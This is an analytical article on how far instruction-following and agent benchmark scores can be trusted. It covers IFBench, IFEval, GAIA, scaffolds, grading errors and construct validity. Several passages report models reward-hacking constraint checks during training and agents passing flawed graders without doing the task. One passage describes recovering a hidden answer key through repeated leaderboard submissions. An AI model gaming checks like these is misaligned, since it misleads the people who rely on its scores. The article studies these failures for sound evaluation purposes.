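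The same researchers trained models in five settings, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using IFBench's training data and rewards. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating for how well replies answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They then tested the models on three other instruction-following benchmarks, which grade replies against written criteria, many of which a simple program could not check. The trained models beat the versions they started from in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

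Some of the drop in ratings is unavoidable, because the raters judged the reply as an answer to the request alone, and any awkward constraint will make that answer worse. But Yoon and colleagues also tried an adjusted reward that did much less harm. It uses the original model to calculate how probable a reply would be if the prompt contained only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," for example, is a very improbable answer to a request for an explanation. Replies that meet a constraint earn a small bonus if they are at least as probable as the original model's reply to the full prompt. They earn nothing if they are more probable than its reply to the bare request, because models otherwise learn to inflate the measure with repetitive text.

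With this reward, the rating stayed at 4.59 and the IFBench score rose to 34.6%, a gain a little under half that of the ordinary method. The models beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons. So the damage came largely from what the training rewarded rather than from practising constraints. The result also suggests that over half of the ordinary method's gain on IFBench may depend on sacrificing some answer quality, though the adjusted reward could also have prevented some real improvement. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces another instruction-following benchmark, also reports that models exploit the checks during training when the score doesn't account for the request.

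### IFBench's own rise

In late November 2026, the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The best models' scores had risen from about 50% to more than 80% in under a year and a half, and the gap between first and third place was about one prompt.

On 11 May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, published an article in which an Artificial Analysis staff member explained why the benchmark had lasted longer than most. He said that labs put more effort into coding and tool use, and that this work rarely improves how well models follow detailed instructions. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index of model ability "due to saturation", but continued to run it on new models.

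The scores from May don't fit that description very well. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. These gaps are much too large to be chance on 300 prompts. Their order is odd because Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index at the time. IFBench separated the leading models, but its ranking had little to do with their general ability. Different training priorities could explain this. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that some models lose points by breaking a constraint when following it would make the answer worse, though nobody has shown this for the Claude models.

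The top IFBench score has barely changed since May, when it was 82.9%. IFBench looks closer to stagnation than saturation, in the terms used for GAIA and IFEval, because the leaders are tied but still fail about a sixth of the prompts. No one can say how many of those prompts a model could pass until they are audited.

### Small changes to IFEval's prompts

Researchers can also look for narrow tuning by altering the original test. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reworded the prompt, three added a harmless extra instruction that the scoring ignored, and three changed a detail of the constraint or the task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words". An automatic check then removed flawed variants.

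A model passes one of the resulting 541 cases only if it meets the constraints in the original prompt and all nine variants. Among 46 models, GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Much of this fall comes from requiring the model to pass all ten prompts. If a model passes each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. GPT-5 scored higher, at 78.4%, as one would expect when the prompts are so similar. The drop therefore doesn't show that the altered prompts were harder for GPT-5 than the originals.

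In the same study, GPT-5 passed both prompts in 93.3% of pairs that included a reworded prompt. It must have passed each prompt at least that often, so rewording lowered its pass rate on single prompts by at most 2.6 points. By the same reasoning, an added instruction lowered it by at most 2.9 points and a changed detail by at most 2.2. GPT-5's IFEval score therefore hardly depends on the exact wording, which is good evidence against narrow tuning to the original prompts but does not rule out narrow tuning to the 25 types of constraint, because every variant uses the same types.

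The study does show inconsistency, which matters to anyone who relies on a model every day. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B sometimes met a limit of "at most 600" words but failed "at most 610", although the second limit is easier to meet.

Narrow tuning can also raise scores on this stricter test. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on additional variants of IFEval's prompts, and its score on the ten-prompt cases rose steadily to over 45%. Training on a general set of instructions lowered the score slightly. They removed only exact copies of the test's variants from the training data, so close paraphrases could have remained, and some of the gain may be due to contamination.

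### Instructions that go against habit

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow instructions that contradict their training. The researchers, from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, listed habits that companies teach to assistants and reversed them to create 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. One type requires working code with no comments. Another requires ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a list or separate paragraphs. Others require a set number of spelling mistakes, or answers to ten easy questions with exactly five correct. Language models grade the replies, with 98% accuracy on examples that human experts had checked.

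OpenAI's o3 scored highest on *Inverse IFEval* in English, with 75.7%, and the lowest score was 30.4%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*, where it scored 40.3%. A version of the same model that reasons before it replies scored 54.2%. The researchers suggest it did better because reasoning gives a model a chance to notice and override its habits.

These results show that a high IFEval score does not guarantee that a model will obey unusual instructions. They are weaker evidence of training for IFEval in particular, since general training to write tidy, correct and well-commented answers would produce the same habits. One of the eight types also seems to measure something other than obedience. It includes a multiple-choice problem about two workshops that make 36 and 40 televisions a day. Over 20 days they make 1,520, but the options run from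 1,516 to 1,519, and a model gets credit for objecting. Claude 4 Opus scored 29.6% on this type but 90.3% on the type that asks for deliberately wrong answers, so the overall score combines different abilities.

### Training on the test task

Narrow tuning affects comparisons between models as well as individual scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation into training. Developers might add question-and-answer examples to the early training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers argue that this makes scores hard to compare, because some developers do much more of it than others, but they do not consider it cheating.

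They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8k. To separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its size and training, they fitted the formula

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in early training, *c*ₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is *θ*, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same *C*.

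The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k. The researchers then trained all the models on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k. This reduced the lead on each test to half a point, which was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

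Memorised answers could also have given newer models an advantage, so the researchers tested that explanation separately. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, are usually scored by which answer a model gives the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no real lead in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Removing the listed options from MMLU cut their lead to less than one point. Changing the format should not change whether a model has seen a question, so the lead probably came from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

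Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose their extra training as a general correction, with every model getting the same sufficient amount of practice on the task before a comparison. To test this, they trained some older models on the task and left others alone. The trained models led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8k, and further training for both groups removed the lead. Models with more computation still scored higher afterwards, so the correction does not make all models equal.

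For IFEval, this would mean training every model on the same large set of constraints before testing. Researchers can do that with open models, but they can't retrain most closed models on equal terms. GAIA would be harder still, because the training would have to include the scaffold. The corrected score also measures how good a model could become with preparation, not how good it is as released. That is useful to a developer choosing a model to build on, but most people use an assistant as it comes.

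### Learning from a hidden test's scores

Withholding a test's answers doesn't prevent narrow tuning, because the score is feedback. A developer who uploads answers to GAIA's leaderboard, changes the scaffold and uploads again can keep whatever raised the score. Some of those changes will be real improvements, and others will just have happened to help on these particular questions.

Luck alone can add a few points to a developer's best score. Suppose a developer submits 22 versions of a system to a 300-question test, all with a true score of 90%. The standard error of each score is 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the average, at about 93%.

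In practice the gain is smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it to 2.3 points. If the correlation is 0.8, which is plausible for successive versions of one system, the gain is 1.5 points. Even 1.5 points is not negligible on a leaderboard where 4.3 points separate first place from fifteenth.

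A developer can also deliberately use the scores to find out which answers are correct. GAIA's leaderboard gives percentages to two decimal places, which is enough to work out the number of correct answers. If two runs of a system disagree on one question, uploading the same file twice with only that answer changed would reveal which run was right, if either was. Repeating this would gradually recover part of the answer key, which is closer to contamination than to tuning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites both 2015 work by Blum and Hardt on this kind of feedback and an attack that used it to climb a public leaderboard. Limiting how often a team may submit slows both approaches. It doesn't help against selection across many teams, because the top score on a long leaderboard is partly luck even if every team submits only once.

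### When practice is simply learning

A developer accused of narrow tuning could reply that any system learns by practice. Users set word limits and ask for particular formats, so a model that has practised thousands of such requests is a better assistant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of tuning to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare.

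The reply is convincing about the practice itself, but whether the score can be taken at face value depends on how well the improvement generalizes. Practice on IFEval's constraints clearly helps with new prompts that use the same constraints. Broad practice also helps with new constraints, as the 19-point gain on IFBench shows. Results are mixed for instructions that a program can't check. Yoon and colleagues' models mostly got worse at these under the standard reward, while both of the models that Li and colleagues trained on IFEval's prompts improved by about four points on FollowBench, a benchmark of this kind. Training on constraints alone made models worse at answering ordinary requests, the task least like the test.

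Training on a wide range of constraints is not enough to rule out narrow tuning. Tülu 3 was trained on 54 types of constraint, in many combinations, and still lost a third of its score on AlpacaEval 2 because none of that training took the quality of the answer into account. To show that a higher IFEval or IFBench score reflects better instruction following, a developer can also report how well the same replies answered the requests.

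## What else moves the score: the software around the model, the budget and the grader

A GAIA score can change by tens of points without any change to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 74.5% of the public questions correctly in one scaffold and 30.9% in another, according to its results page on Princeton's agent leaderboard, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. The lower-scoring run also cost two and a half times as much. The search engine, the number of attempts and the grading rules also affect the score, but scores are often published without these details.

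### The same model in two scaffolds

When two agents get different scores, the cause could be the models or the software around them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tries to separate the two by running many models through the same software. Its control program accepts any agent that follows a simple interface, spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost. The paper reports 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, across nine models and nine benchmarks in web navigation, coding, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

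For GAIA, the team uses the 165 public questions and two scaffolds. One is Open Deep Research, a web research agent from Hugging Face. The other is a "generalist" that the team wrote to work on many benchmarks without changes. The leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* and *HF Open Deep Research* pages, together with its front page, give these results for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Generalist, accuracy | Cost | Open Deep Research, accuracy | Cost |
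|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | $178 | 30.9% | $452 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 | 50.3% | $110 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | $8 | 19.4% | $19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | $273 | 57.6% | $1,686 |

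Changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models. Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-4.1 by 25 points in the generalist scaffold and trails it by 19 in Open Deep Research. Neither scaffold is better for every model, but the generalist scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs of runs that share a model and reasoning setting.

Some of these gaps are so large that a software fault seems more likely than a difference in design. In the generalist scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% at its normal setting and 64.8% with high reasoning. For the other models, a similar change in reasoning setting moved GAIA scores by at most eight points. The paper warns that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. A single change to OpenAI's interface broke several agents, and some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. On three of the other benchmarks, agents hit a technical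 barrier, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

### What more money and more reasoning buy

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning reached 64.2% for $122, or 74 cents a question. Claude Opus 4 in Open Deep Research scored 57.6% for $1,686, more than $10 a question. When accuracy is plotted against cost, the most expensive model is among the agents with the best accuracy for their price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

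Still, on six of the nine benchmarks, agents that processed more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) tended to be more accurate. But token prices differ so much between models that an agent's total cost is a poor guide to how many tokens it processed.

The team also compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Chance would produce a similar result if effort made no difference, so the comparisons show no reliable benefit from higher effort, but they don't show harm either. The high setting for Anthropic's models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens. On GAIA in the generalist scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored eight points higher at that setting and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost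 four points lower. Each difference has a standard error of about five points.

### Why GAIA's official record is so much higher

As of November 2026, the top GAIA score on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was still Sonnet 4.5's 74.5%, because the team had stopped adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The top score on GAIA's own leaderboard is 93.36%, almost 19 points higher.

A combination of four models holds the official record. Hugging Face lists them as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model from the Qwen family and a small Nvidia model that directs the others. On the Princeton leaderboard, GPT-5 alone scored 62.8% in Open Deep Research, and Opus 4.1 scored 68.5% in the generalist scaffold. Most of the other high entries on Steel.dev's list also combine models.

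Most of the Princeton results are also older, from 2025, while the record is from June 2026. But newer models alone don't close the gap. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the Princeton team ran 15 models, released up to May 2026, five times on each public question in the generalist scaffold. The highest GAIA accuracy on the project's *Benchmark* page is 79.2%. The record system did better with older models, which suggests that months of work on a scaffold can raise the score more than switching to a newer model.

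The official board reports only a developer's best run and doesn't require developers to state what it cost. It also uses the withheld questions, while Princeton uses the public ones. Using the withheld questions probably doesn't favour the record system, since the two sets have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), from a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, reports a score of 75.2% on the public questions and 67.1% on the withheld ones, a gap just small enough to be due to chance. Without a run of the record system on the public questions, nobody can tell how much each of these causes contributes to the 19-point difference.

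The JD.com team also tested how much a single tool matters. It kept the agent the same and changed only the search engine:

| Search engine | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| Google | 75.2% |
| DuckDuckGo | 70.9% |
| All three combined | 68.5% |
| Bing | 58.8% |

The 16-point gap between Google and Bing is too large to be chance. It is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst general-purpose models the team tried in the same agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (75.2%) and GPT-4.1 (55.8%). The team suggests that the service it used to search Google allowed finer filtering by date and place. The 75.2% is probably a little high because the team picked the best settings using the same 165 questions on which it reports results.

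### One attempt, three attempts or a vote

An agent may answer a question correctly today and get it wrong tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, this happened even when the researchers told models that allow it to always choose the most probable next token. There are several ways to turn repeated attempts into a score:

- Single-attempt scoring, often written pass@1, counts one answer per question. Researchers can average it over several runs.
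- Any-of-*N* scoring, or pass@*N*, counts a question as solved if at least one of *N* attempts is right.
- Majority-vote scoring counts only the answer that most of the attempts agree on.
- All-of-*N* scoring counts a question only if every attempt is right.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so it succeeds at least once about 94% of the time. It gets at least two of the three attempts right 65% of the time, and all three right 22% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt.

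The effect over a whole benchmark depends on how the failures are spread across questions. The next table compares two imaginary systems that both average 60% on 165 questions. System A has a 60% chance of solving each question. System B always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the others.

| Scoring | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Best of three full runs | about 63% | 60% |
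| Majority vote of three | 65% | 60% |
| Any of three | 94% | 60% |
| All of three | 22% | 60% |

Real agents are between the two, but closer to B. JD.com's agent scored 75.2% with one attempt and 82.4% when a correct answer in any of three attempts counted. If it had the same chance of solving every question, the second score would have been 98%. It missed roughly 41 questions in a typical run, and about 29 of those were questions it missed all three times. The JD.com paper lists both scores for five systems, which gained between 7 and 13 points from the extra attempts.

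Any-of-*N* scores show researchers what a system could do if something else picked its best answer. They are less useful to a user, who has no answer key to tell which answer is right. A majority vote needs no key, so a product can use it. JD.com's agent does something similar: it runs several agents and has another model compare their work before submitting one answer. This raised its score to 75.2%, from 71.5% for the best single design. JD.com's report counts the result as a single attempt, which is fair to the user but hides the extra computation.

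Mixing these scores in one table can change which system appears to be ahead. *Memento* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from stored experience, claims first place on the validation set with an any-of-three score of 87.9%. The next system in its table has 82.4%, with no any-of-three label. If three attempts added even seven points, as they did for JD.com's agent, *Memento*'s single-attempt score would have been about 81%, lower than the next system's. *Agent KB* uses "pass@1" for an answer given after one round of feedback. Because that feedback depends on the correct answer, the result is closer to a second attempt with a hint.

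Papers also mix different sets of questions. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), which introduces a research agent, marks rival scores that come from a 103-question text-only subset of GAIA and those whose sources don't state the number of attempts. *KAIJU* (2026), a paper on controlling how agents execute tasks, uses a different text-only subset with 127 questions. JD.com's table has no such marks, but its first four systems' scores at each level fit a set with 39, 52 and 12 questions, or 103 in all. The table compares these systems with others tested on all 165 questions.

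A single run is also weak evidence of how reliably a model answers any one question. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each question's pass rate from repeated attempts. If every pass rate is equally plausible at the start, one correct answer in one attempt leaves a 95% range of 16% to 99% for that question's pass rate. The paper tests the method on 27 GAIA questions with a small GPT model, and on three other benchmarks. On the two agent benchmarks, repeating only the most uncertain questions took 43% to 44% fewer attempts than repeating every question equally.

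### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors can distort a score even when the agent, budget and number of attempts are known. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after the Princeton team graded the work by hand. The percentages fit a test of about 45 tasks, so grading errors on about eight tasks would account for the difference.

The most systematic study of such faults is by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They examined 17 widely used agent benchmarks, including GAIA, and turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

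- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes the work if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.
- Reporting: the developers explain the benchmark's limits and how to interpret its scores.

Of the ten benchmarks assessed against the full checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, more than an agent running GPT-4o. Some of the customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader only checks that the booking records are correct at the end, so an agent that leaves them untouched passes. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of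 the jobs.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that such flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, which would mean reporting 40% for an agent that deserves 20%. Other errors were smaller. For example, faulty string matching on WebArena, a test of website tasks, raised scores by 5.2%.

GAIA avoids the worst of these problems because an empty reply never matches an answer. It also states the required answer format, as the checklist recommends. Under the checklist, benchmark makers should also freeze the environment at release and keep agents away from the correct answers, but GAIA's questions depend on live websites and its validation answers are online.

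### Matching that is too strict or too loose

GAIA's scoring program can reject a correct answer because of its format. *KAIJU* reports low scores on GAIA and attributes most of the failures to format, because its system wrote out its reasoning and the correct value was often somewhere in that text. This is a weak criticism of GAIA, since the test's instructions ask for only the value. Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow a stated format as a real failure. Still, a low score caused by formatting shows little about how well the system can do research.

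The grading program can also accept wrong answers. In the public discussion *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, Hugging Face user amedhat pointed out that the program deletes all spaces before comparing text. One question, worth 0.6 points on the validation set, asks the system to work out where the spaces belong in a sequence of letters, so copying the letters without spaces would be enough. A member of the GAIA team replied that a system would still have to understand the prompt and the expected answer, and closed the discussion.

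Some researchers replace GAIA's scoring program with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. *DAGent* (2026), another paper on research agents, uses GPT-4o mini for this, with GPT-4.1 deciding borderline cases. *From Inertia to Objectivity* uses a Qwen model. A model can accept "90 patients" for "90", which seems right, but it may also accept a wrong answer that sounds close. The checklist therefore includes evidence of the judge's accuracy. Scores from a model judge and scores from GAIA's own program shouldn't appear in the same table without a warning.

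Even two "exact match" scores may follow different rules. *Memento* describes its matching as ignoring articles such as "the", but GAIA's scoring program doesn't ignore them. If *Memento*'s software worked as described, it would have accepted answers without the article on the two validation questions whose answer keys contain one, which could have raised its score by up to 1.2 points.

### Errors in the answer key

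*Fantastic Bugs*, from the Stanford AI Lab, sorts flawed questions into those with more than one valid reading, those with a wrong answer key, and those where the grading software fails. Its example of a grading failure is a program that rejects "$4.00" because the key is "4". GAIA's grading program handles that case correctly. Ambiguous questions and wrong keys are more serious problems for GAIA.

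Users have reported wrong answers in GAIA's validation key in at least five Hugging Face discussion threads. *OWL* (2025), a system of cooperating agents, attributes 9.6% of its GAIA failures to ambiguous language or questions. The percentages in its error analysis are consistent with 5 failures out of 52, or about 3% of the 165 questions. That is a low estimate of the share of flawed questions, because the analysis covered only those the system failed.

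The full audit of July 2026, which its author posted on Hugging Face, found 27 defective questions (16.4%). Some answer keys became wrong when databases recalculated their figures or websites added missing records. An agent that reads the current page correctly can therefore lose a point it would have won three years earlier, and no change to the scoring program can fix this.

A defect rate of this size is not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of agent tasks. These figures are probably too high. When the researchers ran the method with an earlier Claude model on three benchmarks with known faults, 52% to 71% of the problems it flagged at least partly matched a known fault, though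 some of the others may have been real faults that nobody had listed. Applying that range to the 20.6% figure would give very roughly 11% to 15% for agent tasks.

Removing flawed tasks usually raises scores. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that accuracy rose for all agents on the remaining 26. Agents' confidence also looked better justified, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent appear overconfident.

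### How much of GAIA's last ten points could be key error?

Nobody outside the GAIA team can check the withheld answers, but the audit of the public questions allows an estimate if the two sets have similar faults. Its most certain finding is the nine answers it corrected, or 5.5% of the public questions. With so few cases, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore lose 3 to 10 points. Errors in the answer key could explain between a third and all of the gap between 90% and 100%, with a best guess of a little over half.

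The 18 questions that the auditor removed are harder to count, because a system can still match some faulty keys. If the withheld set had the full 16.4% defect rate, the June 2026 leader would have had to match the key on at least about 60% of the defective questions. That seems high, so the withheld set may well be cleaner than the public one.

Flawed questions also tend to make up a larger share of a strong system's failures, because it solves most of the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports this pattern in a set of 500 software repair tasks. The company examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. If the same share applied to the 20 GAIA questions that the June leader missed, about 12 would be faulty, equivalent to 4 points on the benchmark.

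Such errors lower the score any system can reach by answering correctly, so they don't necessarily change the ranking. But 4 points is twice the gap between first and fifth place, and a system that happens to match a few of the faulty answers could move up several places without being any better.

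## Construct validity: does a high score show a general assistant?

Suppose a system scores 95% on GAIA with a sound answer key, no leaked answers and no lucky runs. The score would be accurate, but researchers would still have to work out which ability it measures. Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

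### A consistent test can measure the wrong thing

The idea of construct validity comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, so researchers infer it from behaviour. Some tests don't need one. An employer can check whether applicants who score high on a block-stacking test do the job better, and a teacher can draw a spelling test from a fixed list of words. Construct validity matters when there is neither an agreed outcome to check scores against nor an agreed list to draw questions from, as is the case for a "general assistant".

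Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is only supposed to predict sweating, that is enough. If its author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. The author then needs to show that scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and that they have little to do with social class or career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relationships a nomological network. The more of them are confirmed, the stronger the evidence that the test measures anxiety, so validity is a matter of degree.

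A test can be consistent without being valid. A tape measure gives the same head circumference every morning, but head circumference doesn't measure intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a test whose items agree very closely with each other may be less valid. For example, 300 questions about football would be a very consistent but poor test of general knowledge. GAIA's scoring program marks the same answer the same way every time, which is useful but doesn't show whether a high scorer is a good assistant.

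Psychologists have since proposed two other accounts of validity. The first requires that the attribute exists and causes the scores. Under the second, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the 1955 account suits language models best. The first alternative would require finding "reasoning" as an identifiable part inside a model, which nobody has yet done, and the second gives little help in defining the ability.

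### GAIA's claim as an argument

Mialon and colleagues wrote that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research, and that a system able to do it "would arguably be a competent General AI". They took that label from a scale that put ChatGPT one level lower. They also cautioned that GAIA is only a first step and not "an absolute general proof" of an assistant's success. The paper doesn't set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the conclusion needs something like these premises:

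1. GAIA's questions are a fair sample of what people ask of assistants.
2. A correct short answer shows that the system carried out the steps.
3. Success on these questions carries over to other tasks, as it would in a person.

If all three hold, a system that solves GAIA is a competent general assistant.

### Do people ask assistants such questions?

A fair sample requires a defined population, such as all the requests users sent to an assistant in one month. GAIA has no such population, since its writers made up questions they considered realistic. The resulting questions lean heavily towards looking things up on the web.

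GAIA's format also excludes many common requests. Every question must have one short answer that stays correct, which rules out requests to improve a cover letter, plan a holiday or give advice on a difficult conversation. All the questions are in English, and many depend on English web pages. By the researchers' figures, this leaves out 80% of the world's population and about half of the web. The only action GAIA requires on a website is clicking. The researchers did not want test runs to spam real sites, so no task involves uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. A system's score therefore does not reflect mistakes such as booking the wrong date.

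The wording of GAIA's questions is unusual too. One question comes with a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The answer must have a plus or minus sign and one decimal place. A shopper would ask whether the ice cream is especially fatty. Mialon and colleagues accept that such details seem unnatural but say they are needed to leave only one right answer. A real user, they write, would ask a vaguer question, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They left that out because it is hard to grade.

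The best defence of GAIA is that a test doesn't have to resemble everyday use. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example cares only about what the block test predicts. GAIA's questions could likewise be odd and still exercise the abilities behind most requests, such as planning, searching and reading files. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the first premise and depends on the third.

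### Two assistants with the same score

Two assistants could both score 90% on GAIA and still handle an ambiguous request differently. For example, a user might ask for last year's sales at the Paris office when the company has offices in Paris, France, and Paris, Texas. One assistant might ask which office the user means, while the other picks France and reports a figure.

Suppose that a fifth of the user's requests have two equally likely readings, and that both assistants get 90% right once they have the correct reading. The first assistant asks the user which reading is correct, so it handles 90% of all requests correctly but asks some extra questions. The second guesses the wrong reading on half of the unclear requests, so it gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45%, or 81%, right overall. Its extra mistakes are hard to notice because they are correct answers to the reading the user didn't intend.

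GAIA can't distinguish between these two assistants, since it was designed to exclude questions with more than one reading. It may even favour the second, because an assistant that replies with a question gets no credit, whereas a guess is sometimes right. Admitting "I couldn't find this" also scores the same as a confident wrong answer.

Equal scores can hide other differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, its consistency there is

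(2*p* − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but a user can learn what to trust the first one with. The project also measures whether agents know when they are likely to be wrong and how they cope with reworded requests and failing tools. Across 15 models, large gains in accuracy came with only small improvements in these qualities.

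### Does a right answer show that the work was done?

The second premise is easier to defend. It combines two criteria from Zhu and colleagues' checklist. Task validity means that only a system with the ability should succeed at the task, and outcome validity means that the grader should pass only successful results. GAIA's exact answers help with both because they are hard to guess. Memorised and leaked answers can still undermine task validity, mainly on the public questions.

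Even a legitimately obtained right answer doesn't show which steps the system took. For example, a system that remembers the federal standard for ice cream doesn't need to search for it. Mialon and colleagues note that systems can solve most questions with different combinations of abilities, so a GAIA score is a poor measure of any single ability, such as reading images.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people as they take a test. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are bad at mathematics. The same method would work for GAIA, where the answer key makes a system's reasoning fairly quick to check. Mialon and colleagues suggested having people or models grade the reasoning but left this for future work. Without such grading, a high score on the withheld questions is decent evidence that a system can get the answers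 by some means, but weaker evidence that a user could check its work, since GAIA doesn't require a system to give its sources.

### Does success carry over, as it would in a person?

If a colleague could answer GAIA's hardest questions, most people would trust them to book a meeting too. That trust has some basis, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a general factor, *g*. The best-supported theory of human abilities is a hierarchy that places *g* above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory.

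AI systems don't have to follow the same pattern. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be an odd combination in a person. Training can also widen the gaps between abilities. The small Qwen model that beat GPT-4.1 on IFBench was almost useless for everyday requests. A GAIA score also depends partly on the scaffold, and software built to fetch web pages reliably may not help at all with drafting a letter.

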